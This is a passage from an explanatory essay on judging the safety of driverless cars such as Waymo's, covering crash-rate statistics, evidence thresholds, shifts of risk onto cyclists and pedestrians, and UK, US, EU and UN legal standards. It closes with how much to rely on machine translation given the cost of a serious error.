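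A good average can hide a bad record in rare conditions. Suppose a fleet drives 99% of its miles in ordinary conditions, at Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and the other 1% in snow, where it crashes at ten times the human benchmark of 3.77. Its overall rate would be 1.04, still 72% below the benchmark. If the fleet then moved to a city with long winters, that average would not predict its crash rate there.

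Waymo's record comes mostly from slow, dry streets. Teoh and colleagues studied crashes from 2021 to 2024 and found that 48% of Waymo's were on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers'. None of Waymo's were on roads with a limit above 45, compared with 20% of human drivers'. Only two of Waymo's 64 crashes were on wet roads. These are shares of crashes, not rates, but they show how little evidence there was about faster roads and rain.

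Stopping when unsure is usually safe on a quiet street, but it can be dangerous on a freeway. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 in San Francisco, in the rain. According to Understanding AI, the car stopped in the right lane, where there was no shoulder. Just over two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people complained of back pain. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes like this one.

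Some evidence suggests that the record carries over to similar cities. Waymo reports that its results stayed consistent as it added airports and more of the Bay Area, and its injury rate varies little between cities. A fleet's injury rate in a new city can also be checked quickly. If human drivers there have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet needs about 0.8 million miles without one to show that it does better. Showing a lower death rate would take hundreds of times as long.

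New software raises the same problem, because Waymo's total pools every version it has used. A version used for one month covers about 17 million miles. If it doubled the injury rate, there would be about 23 injury crashes that month instead of 11, and engineers would probably notice. But a month without a fatal crash would still leave an upper bound on deaths of 18 per 100 million miles, eight times the human rate.

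Waymo therefore decides whether a new version is ready by writing a safety case, a structured argument that no unreasonable risk remains, backed by tests and simulations. It uses its average road record only afterwards, to check that judgement. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock similarly recommended simulations, scenario tests and pilot programmes, because test driving alone could not establish safety in advance. They also recommended rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in.

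### The argument for not waiting

People go on dying in ordinary crashes while regulators wait for strong evidence. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by Kalra and Groves that estimates how many more people could die because of the delay. In one scenario, consumers can buy driverless cars in 2020 that are 10% safer than the average driver. The cars become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of US driving after 40 years. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In another scenario, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People adopt them faster, but by 2070 they have saved only 580,000 lives.

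Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios for the introduction of self-driving cars. Introducing them early saved more lives in the long run in all of the scenarios, and in the short run in most.

About 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. By a rough calculation from that figure, cars that are 10% safer would save about 370 lives a year if they did a tenth of the driving, while cars that are 90% safer would save over 26,000 if they did 80% of it. Almost all the benefit comes from the later, better cars, so the argument for early sales depends on those sales making the better cars arrive or spread sooner. In the model they do, because cars improve with experience on the road. If developers could learn as much from simulations and small fleets, fewer lives would be lost by waiting.

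Public reaction could also reverse the result. Kalra said that a backlash against one crash could halt the industry and cost the most lives of all, and that the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (Kalra's spouse ran a company developing automated vehicles at the time. RAND disclosed this and said it had no influence on the work.)

Waymo's injury record on city streets is already better than most of the range that Kalra and Groves were debating. The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state safety offices, likewise argued in the association's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026) that the standard should be "progress, not perfection", judged over millions of miles and not by a viral video. It is harder to decide how much to rely on companies that haven't published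 their mileage.

### Who bears the remaining risk

A fall in total injuries can hide a rise for one group. In this invented example, people and driverless cars cover the same distance.

| Injured | Human drivers | Driverless cars | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 80 | 40 | −50% |
| Pedestrians | 12 | 10 | −17% |
| Cyclists | 8 | 14 | +75% |
| Total | 100 | 64 | −36% |

This could happen if the software predicted the movements of cars well but those of cyclists badly. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and the law professor William Widen argue in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023) that a company should have to show both that total risk is lower and that it has not shifted risk onto vulnerable people.

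Airbags did shift risk in this way. Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates that frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives in the US between 1975 and 2017, and that their deployment had killed 320 people by the start of 2009. Early designs endangered some occupants, especially children and small adults who sat too close. Manufacturers kept the airbags but redesigned them, which reduced the harm to those occupants and kept the benefit for everyone else.

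Waymo's data show no such shift so far. The ranges below reflect chance in Waymo's own counts and take the human benchmark as exact.

| Crashes that injured someone | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 85% to 97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 74% to 94% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 63% to 92% |

The independent study by Teoh and colleagues includes too few crashes to confirm this. It found three police-reportable crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above the human rate, and one with a pedestrian, 76% below the human rate. The cyclist rate could be anything from 62% lower than the human rate to nearly four times as high. Neither data set separates out children or wheelchair users, so a problem affecting only one of those groups could be hidden.

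Pedestrians, unlike passengers, never agreed to the risk from driverless cars. This is a strong objection when the cars raise a group's risk. It is weak when they lower that risk, since pedestrians never agreed to share the road with drunk drivers either.

Crash rates per mile also don't account for any extra driving the service adds. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* cites a report that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft vehicles, and notes that drivers are killed at ten times the rate of public transport users. A robotaxi trip that replaces a bus ride therefore probably adds risk. Because Waymo's injury crash rate is 82% below the human benchmark, its service reduces injury crashes overall as long as more than 18% of its miles replace human driving. That threshold is low, but the crashes avoided and the crashes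 added may involve different people.

### Errors that a good average does not excuse

Koopman and Widen also argue that a driverless car should not be allowed to drive in ways that would count as negligent in a person. A driver who passes a stopped school bus still has to pay the fine, even after twenty years without a crash. On this view, Waymo's low injury rate would not excuse one of its cars for passing a school bus while children are getting off.

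The rule has a statistical justification as well as a moral one. Deaths are too rare to reveal a dangerous habit in time, so it helps to count illegal passes, which are more common. The 3/n rule also applies to illegal passes. A fleet would have to meet 3,000 stopped buses in a row without a violation to show that it illegally passes fewer than one in 1,000.

No driver can promise never to make a given error, and a fixed rule against one error can cause another. The Cruise car that dragged a woman in 2023 should have stayed where it was. But when a teenager got out of a moving Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025, the car braked and stopped on his foot. Understanding AI reports that it stayed there for more than eight minutes, until emergency crews lifted it off his foot, which was not broken.

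Taking the whole fleet off the road because of one kind of error would also lead to more injuries. If the benchmark is right, having humans drive the 17 million miles that Waymo's cars cover each month would add about 50 injury crashes a month. A narrower restriction, such as keeping the cars off freeways or away from schools at certain hours, avoids the dangerous situation and gives up much less of the safety benefit.

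### Is the average driver too low a bar?

Streetsblog calls "safer than humans" better than nothing but still an unacceptable standard, because human drivers kill so many people. Teoh and colleagues also warn that a lower crash rate than human drivers does not make a car "safe", because the human average includes drunk and distracted driving.

Careful drivers would need to have 82% fewer injury crashes than the average driver to match Waymo. That would be hard, because other people would still run into them. In Waymo's benchmark, an average driver is struck from behind in about 0.3 injury crashes per million miles, which is nearly half of Waymo's rate for injury crashes of all kinds. So Waymo's cars are probably safer than most careful drivers on these streets, although the available data can't prove it.

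A careful driver would still do better than an AI system in some situations, such as at a row of cones across a freeway lane. This higher standard therefore matters most when regulators judge particular manoeuvres. Legal standards differ in how much they require such judgments.

### What the law compares

| Rules | Standard | Average or single failures? |
|---|---|---|
| UK, Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | At least as safe as careful and competent human drivers | Both |
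| US, federal defect law | No defect that creates an unreasonable risk | Failures of one kind |
| EU, Regulation 2022/1426 | No unreasonable risk to occupants or others | Both |
| UN, Regulation 157 | No collision that a competent and careful driver could have prevented | Single situations |

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the standard of a careful and competent human driver. This is deliberately higher than the standard of the average driver, who sometimes falls short of it. The Act also requires the government to frame its safety principles so that automated cars make the roads safer overall. Each car must travel with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law, and inspectors can investigate individual incidents. The government plans for the Act to take full effect in the second half of 2027.

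US federal law does not require regulators to approve a driverless car's software before the car goes on the road. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA can require a recall if it finds a safety defect. A federal appeals court held in 1975 that a significant number of failures, meaning more than a trivial number, can establish a defect. A good record elsewhere does not offset a defect. Waymo had to recall its cars over how they drove around school buses, although it knew of no collisions. States can also restrict driverless cars through permits, as California did when it banned Waymo's driverless freeway trips after a few incidents without injuries.

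The EU regulation on fully automated vehicles suggests, as an example, a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At 25 miles per hour, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, a third of the current US rate. By the 3/n rule, a manufacturer would need 750 million miles without a death to demonstrate that its vehicles meet this limit. No manufacturer could do this before launch, so approval also depends on audits, simulations and tests of specific scenarios. Manufacturers must report serious incidents once the vehicles are in use.

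UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. For cases where another vehicle cuts in ahead, it describes a model driver who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. If that driver could have avoided the crash, the system must avoid it too, however rarely the system crashes otherwise. A broader UN regulation on automated driving, drafted for adoption in 2026, instead requires a safety case and monitoring on the road from manufacturers. UN vehicle regulations apply in the EU, the UK and Japan, among others, but not in the US.

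### Translation: who can check, and what an error would cost

Translation has no equivalent of a crash report, and a better average score is weak evidence about rare but serious errors. Suppose a hospital wants to know that a system gets fewer than one dose in 1,000 wrong. By the 3/n rule, reviewers would have to check 3,000 translated doses and find no errors. At the 6.3 minutes per passage that linguists took in the slow English–Russian evaluation, this would take 315 hours. The result would apply only to the language tested, just as a driving record from Phoenix does not show how safely a system drives in snow.

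Most uses don't need that much evidence. How far to rely on a translation depends on how much harm a serious error would do and whether anyone could notice it.

| Use | Cost of a serious error | Who could notice? | Reasonable reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant menu | Usually small | The waiter | Use the machine's version, but ask about allergies |
| Email from a supplier | A wrong order | The supplier, if asked | Use it, and confirm quantities and dates |
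| Medicine leaflet | Injury or death | Rarely the patient | Have a translator check it, especially doses and negations |
| Police request to search a car | Loss of a legal right | Often neither side | Use an interpreter |

A simple formula helps with cases in between. If p is the chance of a serious error, q the share of such errors that a reviewer would catch and H the cost of the harm, then a review is worth paying for when

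cost of review < p × q × H

If a translation has a 1% chance of a serious error and a reviewer catches half of such errors, a $50 review pays for itself when an error would cost more than $10,000. A better system makes serious errors less likely and so raises that threshold. A hurried reviewer also raises it by catching fewer errors, but a review that catches almost nothing does little to make a dangerous translation safe.

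When no reviewer is available, the people in the conversation can sometimes check the translation themselves. A nurse may discover that the translation left out a "not" by asking the patient to say, in their own words, how many tablets they will take.
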